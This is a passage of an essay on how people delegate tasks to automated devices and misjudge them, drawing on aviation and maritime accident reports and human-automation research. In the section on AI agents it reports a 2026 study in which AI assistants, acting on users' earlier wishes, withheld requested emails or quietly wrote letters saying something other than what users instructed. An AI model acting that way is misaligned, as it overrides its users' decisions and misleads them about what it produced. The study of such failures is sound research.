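| Loud alarm from the autopilot | Usually | No |

The receiver was in the chart room, behind the console where the officer on watch usually sat, so the first two signs were easy to miss. The autopilot did its own dead reckoning and sounded the loud alarm if the GPS position differed from its own by more than 200 metres. Once the GPS was also doing dead reckoning, from the same compass and speed readings, the two positions agreed almost exactly and were both wrong.

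The officers had learned from chopping that an alarm usually sounded when the GPS went wrong. NTSB says that they came to rely on the alarm alone, though it was meant as a backup to the letters on the receiver. Their experience could hardly have corrected this, because if the GPS had ever failed without setting off the alarm, they would probably not have noticed and would have remembered that period as normal service.

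They had other ways of finding the ship's position. Loran-C, a separate radio navigation system, showed the right position when the ship grounded. The navigator and the chief officer said they had compared it with the GPS from time to time, but the NTSB concluded that nobody was deliberately cross-checking, since regular comparison should have revealed the difference. The second officer kept Loran-C as a backup in case the GPS failed, which was useful only if he could tell that the GPS had failed. The master had his officers plot the ship's position on a chart every hour, but they took the positions from the GPS, so the chart always agreed with it.

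They were no more careful about what they saw outside. Early in the evening the chief officer picked up a radar target where he expected the buoy that marks the entrance to the Boston traffic lanes. It was probably a different buoy, about 15 miles away. Glare from the setting sun kept him from seeing it, and he didn't think he needed to. The second officer, who relieved him at eight, never saw the next buoy but told the master he had. His lookouts reported red lights, and later blue and white water dead ahead, but he took no action. Someone had also left the depth alarm at zero, its harbour setting. At the usual three metres, it might have sounded as much as 40 minutes before the grounding.

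NTSB suggests that the officers may have thought a second source of position unnecessary because the GPS had been reliable for three and a half years, though the ship had been in service for only three. If the ship made one voyage a week, it made about 150 in that time. By the 3/n rule, 150 voyages without a serious failure would still be consistent with a serious failure on up to 2 per cent of voyages, or about one a year.

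The second officer could not have learned this confidence from three years of use, because he had joined the ship on 1 May. He had three weeks of training on board, two with the navigator and one with the chief officer, and the NTSB thought he probably had very little practice with malfunctions. He was relying at least partly on his colleagues' experience, and may have picked up their trust in the equipment without their memories of using it.

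The NTSB offers its account of the officers' beliefs as a possibility, and also blames the cruise line's training and the equipment's design. The autopilot's maker had warned in its manual that a navigator overseeing a faultless system might lose interest.

### Experience without clear feedback

The officers had no signal that the device had failed. People can also lack anything to compare a device's performance with. In 2025 METR, an organisation that measures what AI systems can do, ran a trial with 16 experienced open-source software developers. METR randomly allowed or barred AI tools for each of 246 tasks in projects the developers knew well. The developers forecast that the tools would cut their working time by 24 per cent, and afterwards they believed the tools had cut it by 20 per cent. METR found that tasks took 19 per cent longer when AI tools were allowed.

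Doing the work themselves hardly changed the developers' minds. Each did a given task only once, either with the tools or without, so none of them could see how long it would have taken the other way. Waiting for a machine to write something may also feel easier than writing it, and it is natural to assume that easier work is also faster.

The slowdown itself is out of date. METR's 2026 follow-up, with newer tools, pointed towards a speed-up, but METR did not consider the data reliable enough to say how large it was, partly because some developers no longer wanted to take on tasks they might have to do without AI. The 2025 result about the developers' estimates is still useful, because a developer whose work really is 20 per cent faster could be just as unable to tell.

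Even when something plainly goes wrong, a person can draw the wrong lesson from it. Gentry's computer user blames the machine for his own mistake, and will presumably expect too little of it next time. When the second officer of the Royal Majesty couldn't find the buoy, he had evidence that the GPS was wrong, but he blamed the radar. He reasoned that "perhaps the radar did not reflect the buoy", although he had seen buoys in the traffic lanes on earlier trips, both by eye and by radar.

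Mistakes of this kind are easy to make when a person and a device share a task. If a photo is blurred, the autofocus may have missed or the photographer's hand may have moved. The photographer could find out which by putting the camera on a tripod and taking the picture again, but he will only do this if he suspects the autofocus. If he is sure the autofocus works, he will practise holding the camera still instead.

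### Other devices and changed devices

A person may also have learned from the wrong device. Caroline could spend a week driving her sister's car and learn quite accurately how its cruise control behaves in traffic. Her own car may have a button that looks the same, and it will hold its speed in the same way, so everything she notices on an empty road will suggest that the two systems are alike.

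Engineers can make similar assumptions. STN Atlas, which made the Royal Majesty's autopilot, expected any device that identified itself as a GPS receiver to send positions from satellites and to leave the position blank when it had no satellite data. A blank was the most common way to mark missing data under the industry standard of the time. Raytheon's receiver instead kept sending positions and flagged them as invalid. Raytheon assumed that the autopilot would read the flag, but STN Atlas had not programmed it to do so. Each company's expectation was true of much marine equipment but not of the other company's product.

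Devices also change while people own them. Some carmakers send new software to cars overnight, and a driver's cruise control can brake later than it did the day before. Her 300 trips without a failure were with the old version. If the update changed only the steering, those trips may still be good evidence about the braking. But she usually cannot find out what an update changed, so the cautious course is to start counting trips again.

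Physical changes have the same effect. In February 1995 the Royal Majesty's owners moved the GPS antenna from the radar mast to reduce chopping, and afterwards the crew complained about it much less. The connection that came apart in June was at this antenna. The officers had about four months of experience with that part of the system in its new place, not three years. They also had fewer recent reminders that the GPS could lose its signal. At a public forum that NTSB held after the accident, manufacturers raised the general problem of how to keep an integrated system sound as owners add and replace components.

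### Weighing experience against what others say

| | What other people say | A person's own use |
|---|---|---|
| Sample size | Can cover millions of uses | Usually hundreds or thousands of uses |
| Fit to this device | May concern another model or version | This device, in the conditions where she uses it, until something changes |
| Feedback | Investigators can find failures that users missed or misread | Only the failures she notices and blames on the right thing |
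| Incentives | Sellers gain from high expectations, while investigators have nothing to sell | Nobody is selling, but checking takes effort and she may want to think well of her purchase |
| Speed of correction | Often slow, as with Tesla's Autopilot marketing | Sometimes a day for common errors, perhaps never for rare ones |

A driver learns more about what a device does on an ordinary day from a week of use than from most advertising. But the driver has to depend on other people to learn what it does once in 1,000 trips, so neither source is better overall.

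A driver's experience may also conflict with the manual. Suppose Caroline's sister reads in her manual that the system doesn't detect vehicles parked across the lane, and she is 90 per cent sure that this is right. She then makes her 300 trips without incident. If the manual is right, and she meets such a vehicle on one trip in 1,000, the chance of this clean record was 74 per cent. If the manual is wrong and the system never fails, the chance was 100 per cent. She should now be slightly less sure of the manual, at about 87 per cent. In practice, five months without trouble will probably reduce her confidence in it by much more than that.

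## How a task is delegated to a device, and how wrong expectations defeat it

Caroline's sister's cruise control does nothing until she presses a button, however carefully she weighs her evidence. When she presses it, she delegates a task to the device in Gentry's sense. She makes the device's working depend on her, and the device takes on a derived intention, a subgoal that her own intention entails.

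### From clear photos to a focused lens

The photographer at the 100-metre dash intends to take clear photos of the runners, which entails focusing. He presses the shutter button halfway, and the autofocus starts. It would not have started otherwise, so its operation depends causally on him. On Gentry's account, a device's function is a disposition that its manufacturer specified, so the camera had the function of focusing before the photographer pressed the button. When Gentry says that the camera inherits the intention to focus, he means only that pressing the button activates this function.

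Information then passes both ways between the photographer and the camera. He points the camera to choose what it will focus on, and the viewfinder shows him whether the runner is sharp. Gentry thinks this exchange is crucial to turning a person and a device into one system. He finds the same arrangement in work on robots by Crandall and Goodrich, who distinguish the controls a person uses to command a robot from the display that shows information from it.

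Causal dependence alone is not enough for delegation. A cat that steps on the shutter button also starts the autofocus, but it has no intention to take photos, so the camera has none to inherit.

The word "entails" is more problematic. Taking clear photos doesn't strictly require focusing, since a disposable camera's fixed lens keeps most scenes acceptably sharp, and Caroline's intention to reach her parents' house doesn't entail driving at 65. An intention also entails things that nobody means to delegate. The photographer knows that an afternoon of photography runs down the battery, but it would be odd to say that the camera inherited an intention to run it down. A derived intention is better described as a step in the person's plan that he leaves to the device. Focusing is a step in the photographer's plan because of the camera and lens he has chosen, while running down the battery is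 only a side effect.

### What the person keeps

Gentry's definition leaves open whether the person can take the task back. A paper he cites in a footnote, Miller and Parasuraman's *Designing for Flexible Interaction Between Humans and Automation* (2007), is clearer about this. They describe delegation as assigning the subtasks of a larger task "for which the delegating agent retains authority (and responsibility)". They compare it to calling a play in team sports, where the captain can name the play and leave the details to the players, or specify some of them herself. Caroline has this kind of authority because she can disengage the cruise control by touching the brake.

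Tomašev, Franklin and Osindero (2026), in *Intelligent AI Delegation*, seem to take the opposite view. They are interested in AI systems that hand tasks to people and to each other, and their definition of delegation includes a transfer of authority, responsibility and accountability. It normally leaves out tasks simple enough for a subroutine, which would probably exclude autofocus. The two views are compatible if they concern authority over different things. A manager can let an assistant choose a hotel and keep the authority to cancel the trip. Similarly, autofocus sets the lens position, while the photographer decides whether to use it.

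In an older theory, delegation depends mostly on the mind of the person who delegates. In *Towards a Theory of Delegation for Agent-Based Systems* (1998), Castelfranchi and Falcone say that one agent delegates to another when she needs or wants the other's action and includes it in her own plan. In the weakest form, the other agent need not know about it. A driver in fog who follows the tail lights ahead delegates some of her steering in this way. In a stronger form, she causes the other agent to act, and in the strongest, the other agent agrees to act. Pressing a cruise control button is an example of the middle form, because the driver starts the device but there is no agreement between them.

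On this theory, a person can delegate a task that never gets done. Someone who counts on her neighbour to put out the bins has included his action in her plan even if he is on holiday. Gentry would say that she is only relying on him and hasn't delegated the task, because nothing he does depends on her and he hasn't taken the task on. A person can also rely on a device after delegation in Gentry's sense has ended, or when it never began.

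### The right button and the wrong belief

Gentry argues that a device that inherits an intention to do something must presumably be able to do it. What the device inherits therefore "corresponds loosely" to what the person can reasonably expect of it. He concludes that if she expects something unreasonable, the delegation relation does not hold.

This explains why nobody can delegate shooting fire to a camera, but not why one unreasonable expectation should stop a person from delegating anything else. Caroline's cruise control held 65 because she pressed the button, as she wanted and expected, so that subtask meets the definition. She also falsely believed that the car would slow down for traffic. She relied on it to do so but never delegated that task, because the car had no such function.

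So she delegated one subtask but merely relied on the device for another. The danger comes from the second subtask, because nobody is doing it. If she had known the car wouldn't slow down, she would have watched for trucks herself.

Gentry also thinks it very plausible that a person's unreasonable expectation will show in how she handles the device, and that the device needs the right expectations "indicated" to it. But Caroline presses the same button in the same way whatever she believes about trucks. Her belief makes a difference only later, when she doesn't brake, and an ordinary cruise control can't detect this. A car with a camera that tracks the driver's eyes might detect some of it.

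Some false beliefs about a device do not prevent a person from delegating a task to it. A photographer might wrongly think his camera focuses by measuring distance with pulses of sound, as some Polaroid cameras did. He can still leave the focusing to the camera because he correctly expects it to focus.

Suppose another photographer presses the shutter button halfway because he thinks this only measures the light. His press also makes the lens focus, which is a step towards the clear photos he intends. By the definition of delegation alone, the camera has inherited the subgoal. But he doesn't expect it to focus, so he may turn the focus ring by hand and undo its work. Gentry would do better to treat expectation as a separate condition than to derive it from delegation, since the camera has taken on a subtask here and the photographer's beliefs still prevent him and the camera from working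 together.

### Asiana Flight 214

On 6 July 2013 a Boeing 777 from Seoul struck a seawall short of the runway in San Francisco, and three of the 291 passengers died. NTSB's *Crash of Asiana Airlines Flight 214* lists the pilot's "unintended deactivation of automatic airspeed control" among the probable causes. The pilot was a captain with 9,684 hours of experience who was still training on the 777. He had flown it with instructors for 33.5 hours, according to Lacagnina's *Mismanaged Descent* (2014), which draws on the NTSB's full report. The instructor beside him was supervising a trainee for the first time.

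The device was the autothrottle, which moves the levers that set engine power. In its speed mode it works much like cruise control, adjusting the power to hold a speed that the pilot selects. The plane was too high on its approach, and the pilot wanted to descend faster, so he selected an autopilot mode called "flight level change", which takes the plane to the altitude the pilot has set. But he had already set 3,000 feet in case they had to abandon the landing, and the plane was below that, so it began to climb. He disconnected the autopilot and pulled the levers back to idle. This put the autothrottle into "hold" mode, in which it leaves the levers wherever the pilot puts them.

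| Event | Autothrottle's actual mode | What the pilot assumed |
|---|---|---|
| He selects speed mode about 12 nautical miles from the runway | Speed: adjusts power to hold the selected speed | The same |
| He selects flight level change | Thrust: adds power to climb to 3,000 feet | The plane will descend faster |
| He disconnects the autopilot and pulls the levers to idle | Hold: leaves the levers at idle | It is still holding the selected speed |
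| The speed falls below about 124 knots | Hold: still leaves the levers at idle | It will engage by itself and restore the speed |

The last assumption was true of some other modes. Roger Cox, in *Automation exceptions and flight path management*, explains that the autothrottle normally engages by itself if the plane flies too slowly for one second, but not when it is in hold mode. Cox, who investigated the pilots' part in the accident for the NTSB, reports that the levers stayed at idle for 70 seconds while the speed fell from 169 to 109 knots. No one added power until 28 seconds after the speed had dropped below the selected 137 knots.

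The pilot had delegated speed control, in Gentry's sense, during the earlier part of the approach, and he ended that delegation when he pulled the levers back. According to Cox, Boeing designed hold mode so that pilots could adjust the power without switching the autothrottle off. The mode let them keep the authority that Miller and Parasuraman describe, but this pilot used it without knowing. The word HOLD, which should have alerted him, appeared in green on a display in front of each pilot, but neither they nor the third pilot observing noticed it. Lacagnina quotes the NTSB's view that this was unsurprising, because research shows that pilots often miss mode changes they don't expect.

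Gentry's explanation of failed delegation doesn't fit this case well. The autothrottle could hold a selected speed, had been doing so minutes earlier, and would have served the pilot's goal by doing so again. His expectation passes the test of reasonableness if we describe it as "the autothrottle can hold my speed", but not if we use his own words to investigators, that the autothrottle was "always working". Either way, the delegation ended because he cancelled it, not because his expectation was false. The false expectation kept him from finding out that he had cancelled it.

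The crew also came close to restoring automatic speed control by accident. NTSB's *Operational Factors* explains that the autothrottle would have returned to speed mode if both flight directors, which display steering guidance, had been off at the same moment with the autopilot off. The 777's manuals did not mention this effect. The pilot called for the flight directors to be turned off, and each was off at some point, but never both at once. With slightly different timing, the autothrottle would have held the speed as he expected, but for a reason he didn't know about.

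After the accident, Asiana and Boeing disagreed about how reasonable he had been. Asiana argued that its pilots "reasonably believed" the autothrottle would keep the plane fast enough (Lowy and Mendoza, Associated Press, 2014). Boeing answered that there had been "numerous cues" to the falling speed (the trade publication AIN, 2014).

Good evidence supports Asiana's position. Cox found that Boeing's manual was unclear about the exception, the training slides left it out, and the simulator session showed the autothrottle engaging by itself without showing when it wouldn't. FlightGlobal reports that a government test pilot flying the 787, which has a similar system, had not understood the feature either. But UPI (2013) reported that two of the trainee pilot's classmates said an instructor had specifically warned them that the autothrottle would not re-engage from hold, and Cox says the trainee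 was among that instructor's students. The trainee also told investigators that he was not so confident in his knowledge of the system and felt he should study more.

So the manual gave him a decent excuse, though his instructor had weakened it. Cox thinks the crew should have acted whatever they believed about the autothrottle. The sky was clear, they could see the runway, and pushing the levers forward at 500 feet would have saved the plane.

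### Finding a mismatch on paper

Asaf Degani and Michael Heymann's *Formal Verification of Human-Automation Interaction* (2002) presents their method for finding such problems before they cause an accident. An analyst compares two diagrams. One shows the machine's modes and the events that switch it between them. The other shows the same machine as a user understands it from the display and training material. The analyst also decides which differences between modes matter for the user's task, because users can safely ignore many of them.

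The analyst starts the user's diagram and the machine's diagram in matching modes, applies the same event to each, and notes which mode each ends up in. She repeats this until she has covered every combination of modes they can reach. If the diagrams ever differ on something that matters for the task, the user can be wrong about what the machine is doing. The comparison also reveals mode changes that the user doesn't know about, and ones he expects but the machine won't make.

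The Asiana autothrottle makes a convenient example. Suppose the only thing that matters is whether it is controlling the speed.

- When the pilot pulls the levers to idle after selecting flight level change, the machine goes to hold. Nothing in his diagram corresponds to this, so his diagram still has it controlling the speed.
- When the speed falls too low, his diagram has the autothrottle engaging by itself, but the machine stays in hold.
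- When both flight directors are off together, the machine goes back to speed mode, which is another change missing from his diagram.

An analyst could find all of this at a desk, given an accurate description of the machine and of what pilots learn about it.

The method suggests a better version of Gentry's expectation condition. Gentry asks whether the device can produce an output. The pilot was right that the 777 could, but wrong about when it would. For delegation to work, a person only needs correct expectations about whether the device is doing her subtask at a given moment and what would make it stop.

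The result depends on where the user's diagram comes from. If the analyst draws it from an accurate manual, it won't include the false belief of a pilot who forgot what he read. If she assumes that pilots always read the word HOLD when it lights up, the diagram will omit a mismatch that can still occur in the cockpit. She would need to observe pilots as well as read their manuals.

A mismatch between what a person expects of a device and what it does can be corrected by changing either the expectation or the device. In its *Safety Recommendation* (2014), the NTSB asked the US Federal Aviation Administration (FAA) to have Boeing teach pilots when the autothrottle does not protect them from low speed. It also asked for a review of the 777's speed control, to help manufacturers make such systems more intuitive.

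### The GPS that changes the route

A device can fail to do what its users expect, as happened to the pilots in the Asiana accident, or it can do something nobody expected. Gentry approaches the second case by asking how much of a person's plan a device can take over. An employee may change the task his boss gave him to better serve her larger goal, and Gentry sees no reason in principle why a device couldn't do the same.

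His example is a GPS that changes the route to find the fastest one. He thinks control still extends to the GPS as long as he expects it to modify the plan in some way. A problem arises if he expects no change, or if he expects some change but the GPS strays so far that the result no longer even roughly matches his goal. Castelfranchi and Falcone call the successful version critical help, in which the helper achieves what the person wanted by doing something other than what she asked for.

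Expecting a change "in some way" is a weak requirement. Suppose a driver means to stop at a pharmacy on her way home. She knows that her GPS reroutes to avoid traffic, and she enters only her home address. The GPS finds a faster road that misses the pharmacy, and she gets home ten minutes early without her medicine. Whether the result roughly matches her goal has to depend on the whole goal, including the pharmacy, but a device can only work with the part she has entered.

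The other half of the rule can be too strict. If the GPS reroutes her around a closed bridge without telling her, and she thinks she is still on her usual road, then under Gentry's rule she and the GPS are not functionally integrated. That is plausible for the route, which she couldn't describe correctly. But she still controls where she ends up, and she makes every turn herself, so she can ignore the GPS whenever a turn looks wrong. Gentry compares an unexpected reroute to motor control overriding a person's plan, but the comparison is imperfect because the GPS can't turn the wheel.

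### The Boeing 737 MAX

The Boeing 737 MAX had a device, the Maneuvering Characteristics Augmentation System (MCAS), that could move the aircraft's controls without the pilots' input. During manual flight with the flaps up, if a sensor showed the nose too high relative to the oncoming air, MCAS moved the horizontal stabiliser, the small wing at the tail, to push the nose down. It used one sensor at a time, although the aircraft had two.

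Lion Air Flight 610 crashed into the Java Sea on 29 October 2018, killing all 189 people on board. Indonesia's National Transportation Safety Committee found in its final report (2019) that the sensor, which engineers had installed the day before, was reading 21 degrees too high. MCAS repeatedly pushed the nose down, and the crew brought it back up more than 20 times before they lost control. Boeing had not explained MCAS in the pilots' manuals or training. Pulling back on the control column, which stops automatic nose-down trim on earlier 737s, did not stop MCAS.

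Another crew had flown the same aircraft the night before with the same fault. They cut the electric power to the stabiliser and reached Jakarta. The captain reported afterwards that the speed trim system, an older device he knew about, had been running in the wrong direction. Although he named the wrong device, he understood that something was moving the stabiliser and that the crew could stop it, which was enough to lead them to the right switch.

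Flight 610 is a clear case under Gentry's rule, because the pilots did not expect MCAS to act and the result was a disaster. It is less clear whether their control extended to the aircraft's automatic systems until the sensor failed, or never did.

The argument for "until it failed" starts with the ordinary flights. The pilots set the stabiliser with a switch on the control column, an electric motor moved it, and it generally stayed where they wanted it. They had reasonable expectations of this system and engaged it themselves. They lost control at a particular time because a particular part was faulty, just as a driver loses control when a tyre bursts. It would be strange to say that, because the tyre could burst, she had never been in control of the car.

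The argument that the pilots never had control draws on Shepherd's account, in which control depends on what would happen across many circumstances, and these can include a faulty sensor. The aircraft was liable to override its pilots from its first flight, even if nobody had seen it happen. The pilots also had no expectation of MCAS and never engaged it, so two of Gentry's three conditions were missing from the start.

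Both arguments are right, but about different devices. The pilots' control extended to the electric trim, and that control failed on the last flight. It never extended to MCAS, even on days when MCAS would have worked perfectly. MCAS also made their control of the trim less secure than they had reason to think, since a single bad reading could make it counteract the electric trim. A burst tyre is different because drivers know their cars have tyres, whereas the pilots did not know about MCAS.

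A 2019 NTSB report on the assumptions behind the aircraft's safety assessment found that Boeing had also assumed that pilots would recognise an unwanted MCAS movement and correct it. Boeing's simulator tests had not included the sensor failure itself, which set off several other cockpit alerts at once. Its expectation of the pilots was no better founded than the Asiana pilot's expectation of his autothrottle. In effect, Boeing had delegated the subtask of catching MCAS errors to the pilots without telling them.

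Pilots can know what a device might do and still be unable to take the task back from it. After the Lion Air crash, Boeing and the FAA told airlines how to respond to the fault. On 10 March 2019, Ethiopian Airlines Flight 302 crashed after another false sensor reading, killing 157 people. Ethiopia's final report (2022) describes how the crew cut the electric power to the stabiliser, as instructed, but could not then move it by hand. When electric trim was working again, MCAS pushed the nose down once more. The NTSB agreed that MCAS was a cause but objected that the report included too little about the crew's actions, such as leaving the engines at high power, which made the plane fly faster. High speed makes the stabiliser harder to move by hand, so both explanations partly concern this difficulty.

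The FAA let the 737 MAX fly again in November 2020 with a revised MCAS. It compares both sensors, acts only once each time they show the nose too high, and cannot move the stabiliser further than pilots can counter with the control column alone. Pilots must also train for it. Gentry's rule requires only an expectation, which the training gives them. The limit on movement also gives them back some authority.

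### AI agents that choose their own steps

AI agents, which carry out multi-step tasks for users, change plans more often than a GPS does because users leave more of the steps to them. Many people seem to want something like Miller and Parasuraman's arrangement. For *What to Delegate, What to Preserve* (2026), Wheeler, Rammouz and colleagues surveyed 289 American adults who had used AI. In written answers, respondents often wanted an agent to do much of a task while a person stayed involved, checked the work or had the final say.

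Having the final say protects people only if they can see what they are approving. *When History Overrides Intent* (Yang, 2026) examines assistants that act on a user's earlier wishes instead of her current instruction. In one test, six AI models each helped a simulated founder think about taking a company public. The founder then decided to keep it private and asked for an email telling the board so. Of 90 responses, nine carried out the decision, 45 withheld the email, and 36 supplied one that said something else, such as that the plan was on pause.

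Yang also ran an experiment with 360 people, using an assistant whose replies were scripted. Participants first worked with it on a letter supporting an investment, and later told it to write one cancelling it. For 60 of them, the assistant wrote a letter that only suspended the investment. Forty-five of them sent the letter, including 11 who said afterwards that they wanted to cancel. The 60 were no more likely to feel that the assistant had questioned their decision than people whose assistant had obeyed.

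The other 34 who sent the letter said they now wanted suspension. They may have changed their minds before sending it, or accepted the letter and adjusted their stated intention to fit. The letter can't explain all of these changes, because 43 per cent of people with the obedient assistant also ended up preferring suspension. The scenario was fictional, and participants had to choose from fixed options and couldn't edit the letter. The 11 are the clearest cases of failed delegation, because they sent the letter even though it was in front of them, as the word HOLD was in front of the Asiana pilots.

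When the assistant openly objected before writing anything, between 47 and 60 per cent of people sent a letter, compared with 88 per cent when it obeyed. But every letter they sent cancelled the investment. Open objections also kept participants informed, which Gentry thinks is crucial.

In one of the public reports that Yang collected, a programmer who wanted to learn told an assistant at the start of a project not to write complete code for him. When he later asked for a complete piece of code, the assistant declined, and he was delighted. Gentry's rule allows this departure from his request because he expected the assistant to override some of his later requests and because the refusal served his larger goal of learning.

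But the programmer had permitted it as well as expected it, and the difference matters for agents that people know to be unreliable. Suppose a company released an agent with a clear warning that it sometimes did more than its users had authorised. A user who read the warning would expect this, and if her goal was still roughly met when it happened, Gentry's rule would count the result as extended control.

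That can't be right if the agent did something the person had forbidden. The rule uses "expect" to mean "predict", and a person can predict that a device will disobey her without delegating the disobedience to it. A better rule would require that she has authorised changes of that kind. The driver who uses a GPS authorises detours when she chooses the fastest route, and the programmer authorised refusals, but someone who reads a warning has only learned what might go wrong.

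## What people do after a device has failed them

Our photographer comes home from an evening race and finds that most of his photos are blurred. He could stop using the autofocus, keep using it but check every photo, use it only in good light, or carry on as before.

### Four responses to a failure

We can compare these responses using the invented figures from earlier. The autofocus succeeds in 99 per cent of ordinary shots and 20 per cent of shots at dusk. When the photographer focuses by hand, he succeeds in 90 per cent of ordinary shots and 80 per cent of shots at dusk. A fifth of his shots are at dusk.

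| Response | Overall success |
|---|---|
| Carry on as before | 83% |
| Stop using the autofocus | 88% |
| Use it only in ordinary conditions | 95% |
| Use it everywhere, check every photo and retake blurred ones by hand | 97% |

The last figure is right only if he spots every blurred photo and can photograph the scene again, which he can't do at a race.

If he uses the autofocus only in good light, his expectation of it is accurate. Giving it up replaces one error with another, although here the new error does him less harm. Carrying on is a mistake in this example, but if he had always expected one photo in a hundred to be blurred and only one was, it wouldn't be, because he would have nothing to correct.

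To limit their use of a device sensibly, a person has to know what its failures had in common. If Caroline's cruise control fails to slow down for a truck, she can work this out and keep using it to hold her speed. This is harder for the photographer if his photos were blurred in both bright and dark scenes.

In *Humans and Automation* (1997), Parasuraman and Riley gave the two errors their usual names, "misuse" for over-reliance and "disuse" for neglecting a useful device. They add that designers and managers can encourage both by automating tasks without considering the effect on the people who do them. Lee and See (2004), in *Trust in Automation*, use the Royal Majesty as an example of misuse and contrast it with paper mills where some operators rejected automated controllers.

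*A Framework of Automation Use* (Dzindolet, Beck and colleagues, 2001) explains the distinction in terms of a rational user, who relies on an aid when this gives her the best results and ignores it otherwise. On this view, a blurred photo doesn't prove that the photographer was wrong to use autofocus, because he might have done worse focusing by hand.

### Algorithm aversion

In *Algorithm Aversion*, Dietvorst, Simmons and Massey (2015) claim that people lose confidence in an algorithm faster than in a person who makes the same mistake. They introduce this claim with the example of someone who leaves her usual route to work to avoid traffic, and arrives 20 minutes late because the traffic wasn't so bad. She would probably shrug off the mistake if it were her own, but if her GPS had made it, she might be reluctant to use the GPS again in a similar situation.

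"Algorithm Aversion" reports five studies with 2,367 participants in total. In one, 361 people played the part of an admissions officer and predicted how well real business students had done. A statistical model made predictions from the same data. Participants first saw the model's results on 15 students, their own results, both, or neither. They then chose whether to be paid for the model's forecasts or their own on ten more students, at a dollar for each forecast within five percentiles of the truth.

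The model outperformed people in all five studies. But participants who had seen it perform were less likely to choose it, even if they had seen it do better than the human forecaster.

Some loss of confidence was reasonable. The researchers had described the model as sophisticated, and anyone who took this to mean that it would nearly always be right had expected too much. Choosing a worse forecaster is still disuse, but participants had to choose one forecaster for all ten students and couldn't change any of the model's forecasts that looked wrong. In a follow-up, *Overcoming Algorithm Aversion* (2018), the same three researchers found that people were more willing to use an imperfect algorithm if they could modify its forecasts, even slightly. Some of those who abandoned the model in the earlier studies may therefore have objected mainly to having no say in its forecasts.

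*Algorithm appreciation* (Logg, Minson and Moore, 2019) seems to contradict the 2015 result of Dietvorst and his colleagues. In six experiments, lay people followed advice more closely when they thought it came from an algorithm than from a person. Both results could be right if people start with high expectations of algorithms and lose them when they see errors. Dietvorst and his colleagues had allowed that people may trust an algorithm they have no experience of. The two sets of experiments also asked people to do different things. Logg and her colleagues measured how much weight people gave to advice, and a person can give advice some weight without handing over the decision.

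People also neglect good advice that comes from other people. In *Attitudinal predictors of relative reliance on human vs. automated advisors*, Merritt, Sinha and colleagues gave participants in an X-ray screening task simultaneous advice from an automated aid and from what they believed was another person. Participants underused both. What looks like aversion to machines may partly be a preference for one's own judgement.

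But this can't be the whole explanation. In *Benchmarking Automation-Aided Signal Detection*, participants worked with an aid that would be right about 93 per cent of the time if its errors were evenly balanced, and that also displayed how certain each judgement was. They still combined its judgements with their own much less efficiently than pairs of people combined theirs.

### The same kind of aid, misused and disused

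Dzindolet and her colleagues found both over-reliance and disuse with very similar aids. Students looked at about 200 slides of terrain at Fort Sill, a US army base, each for about three-quarters of a second. Around half the slides contained a camouflaged soldier. A computer aid classified each slide as containing a soldier or not, and the students believed it did this by scanning for contrasts that might indicate a soldier.

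In the studies from 1999, students gave their own answer before they saw the aid's. At the end, they chose whether to be paid for their own answers or the aid's on ten randomly chosen slides, at 50 cents in cafeteria coupons per correct answer. Among those who had learned that the aid did far better than they did, 81 per cent chose their own answers. In a related experiment that year, Moes and colleagues found that 67 per cent of students ignored an aid that had made half as many errors as they had.

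In another experiment, students saw the aid's answer first. They answered wrongly 27 per cent of the time when the aid was wrong and 13 per cent of the time when it was right. Dzindolet and colleagues conclude that these students were more prone to over-reliance than disuse, whether their aid was accurate 60, 75 or 90 per cent of the time. They attribute this to automation bias, the tendency to rely on a device's answer instead of looking carefully.

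The comparison between the experiments is suggestive at best, because the students who saw the aid's answer first judged one slide at a time, whereas the others made a single bet. The 27 per cent also includes errors that students would have made without any aid, because some soldiers were hard to see.

The greater tendency to over-rely doesn't mean that over-reliance caused more errors, either. The more often an aid is right, the more errors come from ignoring it and the fewer from following it. If the same two rates applied to an aid that was right 90 per cent of the time, students would make about 12 errors per hundred slides by ignoring it when it was right and about three by following it when it was wrong. With an aid that was right 60 per cent of the time, they would make about eight errors by ignoring it and 11 by following it.

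Dzindolet and other colleagues used the soldier task again in *The Role of Trust in Automation Reliance* (2003), which reports three studies. Students initially considered the aid trustworthy and reliable. After seeing it make errors, they distrusted it even when it was reliable, unless the researchers had explained why it might err. The explanation made students trust the aid and rely on it more, even when that trust was unwarranted.

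Such an explanation ought to help people limit their reliance on the device. Someone who knows that shadows can cause a contrast detector to make mistakes could check again whenever it reports a soldier in the shade. But an explanation can also make errors seem excusable without helping anyone recognise the next one, and people then go from using the device too little to relying on it too much.

Some people carry on as before after a failure. In experiments by Lee and Moray (1992, 1994), described by Dzindolet and her colleagues, participants ran a simulated orange juice plant for two hours a day over three days. They could run each of its three subsystems by hand or automatically, and they rarely switched during a session, even after a subsystem failed. This suggests that people don't always abandon automation when something goes wrong. It isn't clear that the participants should have switched,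 though, because the faulty subsystem failed from time to time under either kind of control.

### When an imperfect aid is worse than none

Diagnostic aids tell a person whether something is present or has gone wrong. In *The Benefits of Imperfect Diagnostic Automation* (2007), Wickens and Dixon estimated how reliable such an aid has to be before it helps at all. Using 35 results from 20 studies, they compared people's performance with and without an aid and fitted a line relating the aid's benefit to its reliability. The line crossed zero at a reliability of about 70 per cent, below which people tended to do worse with the aid than without it. *Dual-Task Performance Consequences of Imperfect Alerting* (2007), which cites their work, puts the threshold at around 75 per cent.

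The threshold exists largely because people don't always know when to ignore an aid. If they did, having one would never make them do worse, except by distracting them. *Dual-Task Performance Consequences of Imperfect Alerting* points out that people may keep depending on an aid below the threshold when they would do better to ignore it. The paper adds that dependence may change with how obvious the aid's errors are, so two equally reliable aids could have different effects.

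The threshold is also an average across people with different abilities. A beginner who is right half the time could gain a lot from an aid that is right 65 per cent of the time, while an expert who is right 95 per cent of the time may gain little even from one that is right 80 per cent of the time.

A single reliability figure can also leave out how rare the hazard is. Suppose an alarm is 75 per cent reliable, meaning it sounds for 75 per cent of hazards and stays silent in 75 per cent of safe situations.

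| How often there is a hazard | Share of alarms that are genuine | Chance of a hazard when the alarm is silent |
|---|---|---|
| Half the time | 75% | 25% |
| One time in 100 | About 3% | About 0.3% |

In the second row, a person who acts on every alarm will waste her effort 97 times in 100. Parasuraman and Riley say that false alarms are a common cause of disuse, often because the people who set the alarm didn't account for how rare the hazard is. She would still be wrong to ignore this alarm altogether if the hazard was serious and a quick look was enough to rule it out, since the hazard is about three times as likely after an alarm as before.

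The threshold also should not be applied to a device that acts, because the estimate comes from aids that give advice, which a person can weigh against her own judgement before acting. Cruise control that held the right speed 75 per cent of the time would be intolerable, because the driver would discover each failure only after the car had sped up or slowed down.

### The cost of checking

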